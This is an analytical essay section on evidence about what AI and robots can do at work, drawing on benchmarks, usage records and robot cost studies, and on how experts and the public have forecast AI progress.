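Brand and Burnham attribute the low Remote Labor Index scores to the length of the projects and to current models' weakness at anything other than text. Length is probably the lesser cause. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks, but its best score was well below GDPval's. That comparison isn't clean, because APEX-Agents was designed to be hard, but the later finding that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects take more hours also suggests that length matters less.

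The type of output therefore seems to matter more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which language models learned from enormous amounts of text. A freelancer who makes a product animation has to work with shapes, movement and sound. Software also held the models back. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktops the testers used, so the models had to use less capable free programs.

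GDPval may also overstate how well AI does this work. About 5 per cent of its tasks require a forecast or analysis of a period that has since ended, so a model that can search the web may find the answer. It is unclear whether the experts judged each document as a paying customer would or were partly swayed by its appearance.

Neither test includes much of what makes office work messy. The AI receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with people, so their index leaves out clients who make vague requests or change their plans. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a near-perfect score on these tests wouldn't mean that AI could replace the workers. They expect people to spend less time producing documents and more time delegating and checking work, as programmers already do.

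A newer test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, gives a result between the two. It covers 122 long professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. The best system listed, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed about 43 per cent. Gemini's average score was much higher, at 77.4 per cent. This suggests that agents often get most of a task right but fail on part of it, so an employer may have to redo the work.

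### Common office work

Records of real use are better evidence about everyday work than a test is. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes Anthropic's analysis of two million records of people and companies using Claude in November 2025. When companies' software sent tasks directly to Claude, the model succeeded at about 60 per cent of those that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 per cent of those that would take more than five hours. The success rate fell to half for tasks that would take a person around 3.5 hours. In ordinary chats, it would not fall to half until tasks reached about 19 hours, probably because users could correct Claude along the way.

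Claude itself judged from the transcripts whether it had succeeded, and people mostly bring a chatbot tasks they expect it to manage. Even so, these success rates were low enough for Anthropic to cut its forecast of how much AI could add to American productivity growth. Allowing for failures reduced the forecast from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2, and allowing for tasks that AI can't speed up reduced it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

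Anthropic also used these records to predict which part of a job people would keep. It expects AI to take over travel agents' planning and leave them the ticketing and payments. Online booking had the opposite effect, taking over ticketing and leaving agents to plan trips for richer clients. Perhaps AI will plan the simple trips and people will plan the demanding ones. The records would then show mainly simple trips, because they come from people content to ask a chatbot.

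Everyday work on a computer is about as exposed to AI as programming. According to CBS News' *Anthropic is tracking which jobs are most exposed to AI*, Anthropic ranked computer programmers most exposed in March 2026, with 75 per cent of their tasks exposed. Customer service representatives came next at 70 per cent, and data entry keyers had 67 per cent. Cooks, lifeguards and bartenders were among the least exposed. The ranking depends far more on whether the work happens on a screen than on how much training it needs. Anthropic found limited evidence that AI had affected employment so far.

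### How much physical work robots can do

The cooks and bartenders rank low because a language model has no hands. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) asks how far today's robots fill the gap. The study covers about 900 American occupations and 19,000 tasks, and weights each task by the time people spend on it. It grades physical tasks by how carefully someone would have to arrange the surroundings for the robot. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) gives the levels and most of the shares:

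| Level | What a robot can do | Share of physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | It can't do the task | 26.3% |
| E1 | It can do the task only in a place built for it, such as an assembly line | 49.8% |
| E2 and E3 | It can do the task in an orderly workplace such as a warehouse (E2) or an unpredictable one such as a public road (E3) | 23.9% |

Robots can therefore do about three-quarters of physical tasks, which account for 34 per cent of all the hours that Americans work. But two-thirds of the tasks they can do are at E1, where somebody must first build the workplace around the robot. In workplaces as they stand, robots can do closer to a quarter of physical tasks. The lower figure is more relevant to cleaning and caring, because nobody will rebuild a patient's flat to suit a robot.

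Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* reports that Claude did some of the grading. Language models were not very consistent when researchers asked them to rate how automatable tasks are, so the difference between 70 and 75 per cent probably means little. The broad ranking of jobs is more believable because it matches what companies have deployed. Taxi drivers come first, averaging 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 3, and most of the others in the top ten also drive vehicles, such as vans, tractors and road rollers.

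Warehouse workers also rank high. Robots can pick, pack, label and seal goods in a building designed for them. Restocking a shop shelf also involves moving goods, but it is harder because customers walk past and put things back in the wrong place. Nurses and general repair workers rank low. Robots can do little of their work even in highly controlled surroundings, because it takes dexterity and, in nursing, contact with a person who may be frightened or in pain.

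Language models and robots mostly cover different work. Anthropic estimates that one or the other could do or help with about 80 per cent of tasks, weighted by working time. The remaining work is either highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. Robots are most likely to affect lower-paid workers. Jobs most exposed to robots pay an average of $22.88 an hour, compared with $52.97 for unexposed jobs, according to El Español. Jobs more exposed to language models tend to pay more.

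Robots have improved more slowly than software. Each year for the past 50 years, they have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they couldn't do the year before. At that rate, they would take about 34 years to become able to do half of the physical work they can't do now, and about 12 per cent of physical tasks would still be at E0 after 40 years. Progress may speed up, since most of those 50 years came before robots that learn from examples. But even at 4 per cent a year, robots wouldn't be able to do half of today's E0 tasks until the 2040s.

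### What robots cost

Even where a robot can do a task, a person is nearly always cheaper. Anthropic found that robots can compete on cost for 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling by about 3 per cent a year, as they have in the past, the share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

Hand packers are among the few workers who cost about as much as a robot that does their job. The robot costs about $45,400 a year, and the packer costs $49,000. For welders, cleaners and dishwashers, a robot costs between 3.8 and almost 6 times as much as a person. Welding itself is easy for a machine. 최 (2026) explains in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that the expense comes from the tasks around it, such as moving heavy parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result. Each of these tasks needs another machine or a person. Robot cleaners are slow and do only some of the steps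 in cleaning.

The forecast depends heavily on how fast robot prices fall. At 3 per cent a year, they fall by about 70 per cent in 40 years. If wages didn't change, a robot that now costs 3.8 times as much as a worker would take about 44 years to match the worker's cost, and one that costs 6 times as much would take about 59 years. If prices fell by 10 per cent a year, the times would be about 13 and 17 years. A sudden price cut would make little difference at first, because for most tasks robots still cost far more than workers. A further drop of 20 per cent would raise the share of working time for which robots are cost-competitive from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent.

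Past prices may be a poor guide, because most robots so far have been factory machines that repeat a fixed set of movements. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), another review for Epoch AI, lists newer machines that already cost much less than a packer's annual pay. The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, costs $13,500, and 1X's Neo costs $20,000 or $500 a month. But these robots lack the ability to do the work. The G1 can water plants, but it pours water onto the leaves and the floor, and Neo's demonstration of the same chore doesn't appear to have been autonomous.

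Anthropic counts only paid jobs, but much everyday work is unpaid housework. At the median American wage for cleaners, $500 a month buys about 30 hours of cleaning. Households might pay that for a robot that did much less, if it did the chores they dislike most while they were out.

### Why homes and hands are hard

Rivière and Denain judged robots on specific tasks, asking whether the machines worked reliably, how fast they were and whether they could cope with new places and objects. They left out robots that follow a script or have a person at the controls. Their results for six tasks show how quickly performance drops outside the warehouse:

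| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable, on roboticists' estimates |
| Folding laundry | Works in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the lab | Works in new homes but often fails at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Serious limits in the lab | Robots do separate parts, none does the whole job |
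| Taking out the rubbish | Serious limits in the lab | No robot has taken the bag out of the bin and closed it |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | No general robot has made pasta or a salad |

Most of these figures come from the companies that make the robots, and no independent group has reproduced them. The best-measured trial of a household chore took place outside the home. A DYNA Robotics robot worked for 24 hours without help and folded more than 850 napkins, with a success rate of 99.4 per cent, at about 60 per cent of human speed. The company's robots then folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent met the quality standard.

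A napkin is flat, square and the same every time. The 95 per cent success rate on T-shirts comes from Physical Intelligence, another robotics company. At that rate, a load of 20 would have one badly folded shirt on average and a 36 per cent chance of having none. That is tolerable, because the owner can refold a shirt. At the 75 per cent success rate for jeans, one pair in four would need refolding, and the robot takes at least ten times as long as a person to fold a pair.

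The same success rate is less useful in cooking than in some other chores, because overcooked pasta can't be uncooked, the steps have to happen on time, and the worst failure is a fire. Robots have grilled meat and made a sandwich, but people peeled and cut the ingredients for the grill beforehand. No robot has learned a new recipe by building on the ones it already knew.

Kitchen cleaning is closer to being automated, though unfamiliar homes make it harder. Figure's humanoid can load a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, but it handles only larger items, not cutlery. Physical Intelligence's robot arms can wipe surfaces and put things away, sometimes in homes that were not in their training data. Often the difficulty comes from the condition of the objects rather than the room. Loading a nearly full dishwasher is a different problem from loading an empty one, and dried sauce is different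 from fresh, but nobody has tested robots on such changes. Warehouse managers avoid this kind of variation by keeping the same shelves, lighting and containers every day, while the objects in a home change, for example when a family buys new pans.

Handling objects takes more precision than moving around. A robot can safely be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. It also has to judge how hard to grip, and many robots have little sense of touch. When Physical Intelligence taught a robot to turn a key in a lock, the person who had set the challenge called it "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". The robot took five times as long as a person, and the company didn't show it opening any other lock. The company's robots succeeded about half the time across the set of difficult tasks that included the key.

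Companies can't easily solve this by giving robots more practice, because skills learned in simulation often transfer poorly to the real world and there is a shortage of recordings of people using their hands. Physical Intelligence trained its bedroom-tidying robot on data from about 104 homes. That was enough for it to work in homes it had never been in, which is a good sign for the approach, but those homes are a tiny sample of the ways people keep their bedrooms.

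An experiment with a robot dog distinguishes the difficulty of programming a robot from the difficulty of controlling one. In June 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 connect to a four-legged robot, read its camera and distance sensor, and write programs to move it, while a researcher did little more than plug in a laptop and approve commands. OKDiario's *La ciencia asegura que la IA se acerca demasiado rápido* reports that Claude took 9 minutes 35 seconds on four tasks. A team of Anthropic employees, none of them roboticists, had taken 361 minutes on the same tasks without AI, and a second team had taken 181 minutes with an earlier Claude.

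The last task was to bring back a beach ball, which a family dog can do. Claude got the robot behind the ball but couldn't push it accurately to the starting point, because that requires repeatedly watching how the ball rolls and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to program the robot to do it. Anthropic said the experiment was not a breakthrough in robotics, according to @IT's *AIがロボット犬を自律操作 Anthropic「フィジカル・エージェンティックAIの時代に入りつつある」* (2026). The test was small, with three runs and one robot, but Claude did in minutes the engineering that had taken people a working day, and failed to bring back the ball.

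### Driverless taxis

City driving is the clearest case of an everyday skill that machines have largely mastered. In 2003, Autor and colleagues gave it as an example of work that computers could not do. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo, and from 2020 the public in Phoenix could hail a car with no driver. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain described self-driving cars as widely deployed, although the cars still worked only in certain areas and sometimes with people monitoring them.

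Self-driving taxis took about 11 years to go from a well-funded start to a public service in one city, and several more to spread. Progress was faster on the Remote Labor Index, where the best score rose sixfold in under a year. Driving is a weak-link problem, so a car that drives well 99 per cent of the time is useless as a taxi, but a freelance designer's client can reject a bad drawing.

Rivière and Denain think navigation came first because small errors in position rarely matter and simulation carries over to the real world better than it does for handling objects. This explanation fits delivery robots on pavements better than it fits driverless cars, which pass within a metre of cyclists. But both do their job without touching anything except the ground. Cleaners, cooks and nurses touch things all day, so the success of driverless taxis is weak evidence that household robots will follow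 on a similar schedule.

Machines have mastered driving, but they have not replaced most drivers. Millions of Americans drive lorries, vans and taxis for a living, and they account for well over 0.3 per cent of working time. Anthropic's figures therefore imply that human drivers are still cheaper for most driving, six years after passengers could first hail a driverless car.

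## How do experts and laypeople judge what is hard for AI, and how well have they done?

Most people guess what AI can do from a handful of its answers, such as a chatbot solving an equation or miscounting the letters in a word. This method works well for judging people. Suppose a strong student gets 98 per cent of easy questions and 50 per cent of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 70 per cent and 10 per cent. The weak student is 15 times as likely to fail an easy question, but only 1.8 times as likely to fail a hard one. A teacher who sees a student fail an easy question therefore has good reason to suspect the student is weak.

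Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI in the same way. They call the habit human projection, and describe it as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI,

where λ is 0 for someone who doesn't project at all and 1 for someone who assumes that AI finds hard exactly what people find hard.

One study used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. People answered 67 per cent correctly on average, and ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) answered 82 per cent correctly. ChatGPT failed about one problem in five whether people found the problem easy or hard, so difficulty for people did not predict difficulty for ChatGPT.

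The participants still used human difficulty as a guide. The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's answers expected it to solve about 90 per cent of the easiest problems and 65 per cent of the hardest, which overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. Another 222 people made predictions about a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell twice as steeply with difficulty. But among the tenth of this group who thought most highly of other people's mathematics, estimates fell at almost the same rate as in the ChatGPT group. Participants therefore seem to have treated ChatGPT much like a person who is good at maths.

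Dreyfuss and Raux then showed each participant one of ChatGPT's answers to a different problem and asked for a new estimate. A failure on an easy problem lowered confidence more than a failure on a hard one, but only by about 5 percentage points in their regression estimates. A success on one of the hardest problems raised confidence by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. Impressive answers therefore seem to mislead people more than silly mistakes do.

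Silly mistakes had a clearer effect in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Answers about where to install the seat or about brands of baby food are both useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Among parents who saw errors of the baby-food kind, 39 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of parents who saw more human-like errors. Fewer also went on to use Dewey (1.3 against 3.3 per cent), though these figures represent only about 6 and 15 people. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless, and most of Dewey's answers are useful.

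Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks from standard AI tests, of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and guessing where else it would succeed. People generalise consistently enough for software to predict their guesses. But when mistakes are costly, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it, because people misjudge where it is strong. Dreyfuss and Raux note that people in this study carried conclusions over from mathematics to physics but not to literature. News of the Riemann proof would therefore probably raise people's confidence in AI's physics more than in its ability to plan a trip.

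Both studies used models that are now old and questions with a right answer. How hard people find a task may be a better guide to AI performance elsewhere. Models do worse on METR's programming tasks as the tasks take people longer, but they don't do worse on longer freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Judging AI by what people find hard misleads in only some kinds of work, and people can't easily tell which.

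### Deciding when to use AI

A person who projects human difficulty will conclude that if AI is better than people at hard problems, it must be better at easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by letting participants hand 60 problems to either a person or an AI system. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, and the AI system solved 66 per cent of both. On ten problems of each kind, the best policy is to give the easy ones to a person and the hard ones to AI:

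| Policy | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People do everything | 10.1 |
| AI does everything | 13.2 |
| People do the easy problems, AI the hard ones | 14.4 |

Participants learned after every choice whether the answer was right. Even so, 34 per cent ended up giving everything to AI when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15 per cent when the researchers described the same system as a "black box". The share who found the best policy was 55 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that human-like chatbots encourage people to make the mistake of giving everything to AI.

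The popular version of the research-last view relies on the same inference, that a machine able to do research could surely do simple work. Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, instead argue for the view from a list of the abilities that research needs.

People also misjudge whether AI saves them time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 participants on short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. Participants expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant. On the easier versions, people took 10 seconds longer with AI. Writing the prompt was the slowest part, and 41 per cent of the prompts were just copied and pasted instructions.

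The participants predicted fairly accurately how long they would take without AI, but using AI took twice as long as they expected. Trying it did not correct them. People who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of the next ones, compared with 27.7 per cent among people who had worked alone. Yu and colleagues studied only tasks that take less than five minutes, where the time spent typing matters most. But they also cite an experiment in which AI slowed professional software developers by 19 per cent, contrary to expectations. So people who correctly judge that AI can do a task may still be wrong to expect it to save time.

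### Where experts and the public disagree

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Participants rated how likely each was and whether it would be good or bad. The scale runs from −100 to +100, so a score of 40 is not a 40 per cent probability. These are some of the statements closest to work and research:

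| "In ten years, AI…" | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 87 | 39 | 60 | 18 |
| serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | 65 | 34 | 30 | 18 |
| independently drives cars | 60 | 69 | 50 | 4 |
| can optimise itself | 58 | 45 | 29 | −10 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 3 | −34 |
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | 25 | 30 | 25 | −15 |
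| independently writes scientific articles | 19 | 44 | −14 | −10 |
| runs companies | −25 | −7 | −22 | −34 |

Each person rated only 15 statements, so about 25 experts rated each statement, and an expert average could easily be off by 20 points. The gap between experts and the public on everyday help is too large to be chance. The two groups may not differ at all on how likely AI is to optimise itself or overtake human abilities, but experts think both would be good and the public thinks both would be bad. They also roughly agree on how likely driverless cars and the loss of many jobs are. However, experts welcome driverless cars while the public is nearly neutral about them, and the public thinks the loss of jobs would be bad while experts are nearly neutral. Teaching the public what AI can do would probably change few minds on these subjects, because the disagreement is about what people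 want.

Experts thought AI was far more likely to help with everyday tasks than to write scientific articles by itself, while the public thought the two were about equally likely. The experts' answers therefore fit the view that research will be automated last better than the public's do. But helping is easier than working independently, which explains part of the gap between the experts' two estimates, and writing an article is only one part of research.

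American surveys give a similar picture. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts from the second half of 2024. About three-quarters of each group expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers over 20 years, and about half or more expected the same for journalists, software engineers and factory workers. The groups disagreed most about truck drivers, with 62 per cent of experts but only 33 per cent of the public expecting fewer jobs. The public was more likely than experts to expect losses among teachers, musicians and doctors.

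Americans did not put truck drivers near the top of Pew's list, even though most adults can drive, which suggests they weren't just assuming that whatever is easy for people is easy for AI. Brauner's German respondents did expect AI to drive cars. Americans may have been less impressed by self-driving technology, or they may have believed AI could drive but doubted that companies would dismiss the drivers. Pew asked about the number of jobs, which depends on wages, laws and customers as well as on what AI can do.

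In June 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 2,000 American adults which of 30 tasks AI would do better than trained professionals within ten years. For translation, 55 per cent expected this, followed by 46 per cent for weather forecasting, 43 per cent for both technical support and creating software, and 41 per cent for designing buildings. Only 12 per cent expected it for child care or elder care, and 16 per cent for therapy. Expectations for cooking were also low.

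Laypeople's judgments are nearly the opposite of what the research-last view would predict. They rank technical work that takes years of training as easier for AI than care work that many people do at home without any. They seem to judge a task less by how hard it is for people than by whether it involves technical analysis or sympathy. This rule is crude, but it overlaps with the distinction between digital and physical work, which has predicted AI's progress fairly well.

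### AI researchers on their own job

AI researchers have been more inclined to put research last. Since 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In the first round, 352 of the 1,634 people they contacted replied. The respondents expected AI to write high-school essays in about ten years and do original high-level mathematical research in nearly 50. They put AI research last of all the occupations in the survey, about 80 years away, but expected machines to drive trucks by 2027 and work in shops by 2031.

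Self-regard might have led researchers to rank their own job as the last to be automated. They might also know it better than other jobs. Someone who has never written a novel or run a shop imagines a simple version of the work, while a researcher remembers the failed training runs. Or they might have assumed, like anyone else, that AI research would be hard for AI because it is hard for people.

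Several results suggest that self-regard is not the main reason. Experts in Pew's survey did not exempt software engineers, whose work is close to their own. Workers in all sorts of jobs also seem to make an exception for the work they know. In YouGov's poll, 54 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 33 per cent of workers expected it to do so in their own industry. Closer knowledge of the work explains this at least as well as pride does, though optimism about one's own future would also explain it.

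Knowing a job well can lead researchers to predict its automation too late if they don't know the AI systems equally well. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, which suggests they did not think it was 70 years away. Researchers at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Both groups know what research involves, but company staff also see new models before anyone else. However, company staff have money and reputations at stake in AI's success, and people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join those companies.

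Researchers also judge parts of their work very differently from the whole. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecasts gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune a language model without help, which is ordinary work for an AI researcher.

### Why tasks and occupations gave different dates

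AI Impacts asked about the automation of all work in two ways. One question asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The dates by which researchers gave a 50 per cent chance were decades apart:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
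|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2062 | 2139 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is a set of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. If anything, the occupation question should give the earlier date, because it allows a different purpose-built machine for each job. The 2016 answers also conflict on AI research. Researchers expected machines to do every task by 2062, but not to do AI research, which consists of tasks, until about 2096.

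Luis Garicano's argument about messy jobs suggests one sensible explanation for the gap, which is that machines could do every listed task in a job and still not be able to coordinate them. But coordination is also work that a person does, so a researcher who takes "every task" literally should include it. A delay of 70 or 100 years also seems far too long for coordination alone to explain.

It seems more likely that the words bring different things to mind. "Task" suggests something small with a clear end, like the problems in an AI test, while "occupation" suggests a particular person, perhaps a surgeon or a priest, who is hard to imagine replacing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that surveys attract researchers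 who are optimistic about their field. In 2023, AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which makes that risk less worrying, though optimists may still be more likely to become AI researchers.

The wording therefore explains much of why survey respondents expect AI research to be automated so late. AI Impacts listed "AI researcher" as an occupation, and its respondents give late dates for occupations in general. The wording doesn't explain why they put AI research later than the other occupations on the list. Their closer knowledge of the job still seems the best explanation for that.

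*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public who answer monthly surveys for the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance. But it had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that this scenario fitted best. The institute corrected its wording after criticism from a blogger who writes as titotal, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* shows.

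The two numbers would match if everyone were sure to agree in 2030 about what had happened. Otherwise, an expert who thought rapid progress impossible could still answer 23 per cent, because she expected 23 per cent of her colleagues to conclude wrongly that it had happened.

### How the forecasts have turned out

The 2016 survey is old enough to score in part.

| Work | 2016 forecast | Position in late 2026 |
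|---|---|---|
| High-school essays | About 2026 | Chatbots could write them by about 2023 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 | Driverless taxis run in some cities, but people are still cheaper for most driving |
| Working in a shop | 2031 | Robots still struggle with shelves that customers disturb |
| Original mathematical research | Mid-2060s | AI has settled many open problems, some of them with an expert's guidance |
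| AI research | About 2096 | AI does much of the engineering, and people still set the priorities |

The forecast for mathematics was the worst. It was almost 40 years too late if solving important open problems is enough, and less if the machine must also choose them. The forecasts for trucks and shops look reasonable or slightly too early. So in 2016 researchers predicted dates that were far too late for research and about right for everyday physical work, and they had the order partly backwards.

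Any table scoring these forecasts in 2026 will make forecasters look too cautious. If AI does a task decades earlier than forecast, the error shows up at once, but if a task forecast for 2096 takes until 2150, nobody will know the forecast was wrong until 2096. The forecasts for truck driving and shop work are useful because their dates are near enough to show whether forecasters expected AI too soon.

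The researchers' revisions also suggest that their earlier forecasts were too cautious. Their predicted date for AI being able to do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT's release. Good forecasts should not have changed so much because of one product. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the 2024 survey, summarizes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

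AI may already have reached some milestones earlier than forecast in 2023. One forecast was that AI would be able to fine-tune a language model by 2028. That is easier than the engineering that agents did for two unpublished AI papers by July 2026, so AI has probably reached this milestone already.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of LEAP's experts in 2025 gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 per cent. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, appeared in November 2026.

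One common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which for an event that happened is

(1 − *p*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the Riemann proof counts, an expert who said 81 per cent scores 0.04 and one who said 30 per cent scores 0.49. A mathematician directed the search, so a strict judge might not count it, and one event can't show that a forecaster is bad.

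Even the optimists would have been surprised by the date. If the chance had been the same every year, an 81 per cent chance by 2040 would mean about 10 per cent a year, and a 30 per cent chance about 2 per cent. Most experts probably expected progress to speed up, so they would have put the chance in 2026 even lower.

YouGov's respondents were thinking ten years ahead, to 2033. Their predictions look good so far, since AI has changed software far more than care work. But laypeople gave no dates for separate tasks and did not have to choose between mathematics and driving, so it was easier for them to be right.

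### Rating what AI can do now

Experts have trouble agreeing even on what existing AI systems can do. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes two trials in 2022. Twelve computer scientists rated AI on 13 practical tasks from German and American licensing tests for jobs such as cosmetologist, nurse, metalworker and dental assistant. They scored each task from 0 (AI cannot do it) to 100 per cent (it can).

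The 12 experts considered the same 13 tasks and the same technology, but each expert's average confidence across the tasks ranged from 30 per cent for the most sceptical to 73 per cent for the most optimistic. At least seven of them gave the same yes-or-no answer on nine tasks, which is a fairly low bar for agreement, and they split on the other four. The four robotics specialists were somewhat more optimistic than the rest, but four people are too few to support a conclusion.

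Part of the trouble was that computer scientists do not know these jobs. Some experts searched the internet to find out what cosmetologists and nurses do. The instructions for one task, making a 3D computer model, did not specify whether the object was a cup or a car. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings. A manicure, described briefly, got 35 per cent, and a chemical wave, described at length, got 19 per cent. A manicure may really be easier for a machine, but a short description also leaves out the details that make a job hard. Laypeople have the same problem, since they underestimate jobs they know little about.

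For the second trial, the OECD added videos and asked the experts to rate AI on 18 separate abilities instead of whole tasks. The experts found the categories unclear and struggled to compare AI with people. Breaking work into abilities gives experts more questions that they don't know how to answer, even though it looks more scientific.

The experts' doubts about AI have held up much better for physical work, such as winding hair around rods or finishing a metal part, than for language and reasoning. They generally rated AI lower on physical work. Within language and reasoning, they thought AI had most trouble with talking to patients, presenting new ideas and combining knowledge into a product design, and moderate trouble with writing concisely for a particular reader and documenting work steps. ChatGPT came out a few months later, and in follow-up meetings the experts acknowledged that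 it had narrowed some of the moderate gaps. Similarly, the AI researchers' 2016 forecasts have proved poor on mathematics and much better on driving and shop work.

### Whom to trust on which question

AI researchers, especially those who work with the newest models, are the best informed about desk tasks with a clear result. But their forecasts for these tasks have tended to be too late, so the true dates are probably earlier than they predict. Testing AI on real tasks is a better guide to what it can do today than any opinion. For example, the OECD's 12 experts could not settle whether AI could do a manicure, which a trial with a robot would have shown.

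AI researchers know much less about other people's jobs than about their own. A hotel cleaner knows what a job description leaves out, such as guests who refuse to leave the room. The best way to judge whether AI could do a whole job would be to have workers list its tasks and AI researchers rate whether AI could do each one. Both groups would have to allow for their likely biases, since workers tend to think their own job is safer than others and researchers have no experience of the jobs they are rating. AI researchers' estimates for their own job deserve some weight because they know both the work and the technology. But they deserve less weight than that expertise might suggest, because AI researchers once predicted that their job would be the last on a list of occupations to be automated.

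Experts and laypeople have both been sceptical that AI can do care work and skilled handwork, and so far both have been right, so it matters less whom we ask about these tasks. Laypeople are poor judges of whether AI saves time, even on tasks they do themselves. Skilled users can be wrong about this too, as were the developers who were slower with AI, so we have to measure it to know.

Nobody has a track record that we can check on forecasting how fast AI research could accelerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked for the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 per cent, and superforecasters, who are generalists with good records on other questions, gave 8 per cent. Forecasters raised their estimates to 18 per cent when told to assume that AI beat human researchers on month-long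 projects. Superforecasters' success at predicting elections may not carry over to AI progress, and experts can overrate the importance of their own field. The conditional question is more useful than the first two estimates because it shows what would change the sceptics' minds.

The public's opinions about whether these changes would be good are separate from its forecasts, and experts are no better placed to judge what would be good. Brauner's respondents largely agreed with the experts that AI would soon drive cars, but they did not much want it to.
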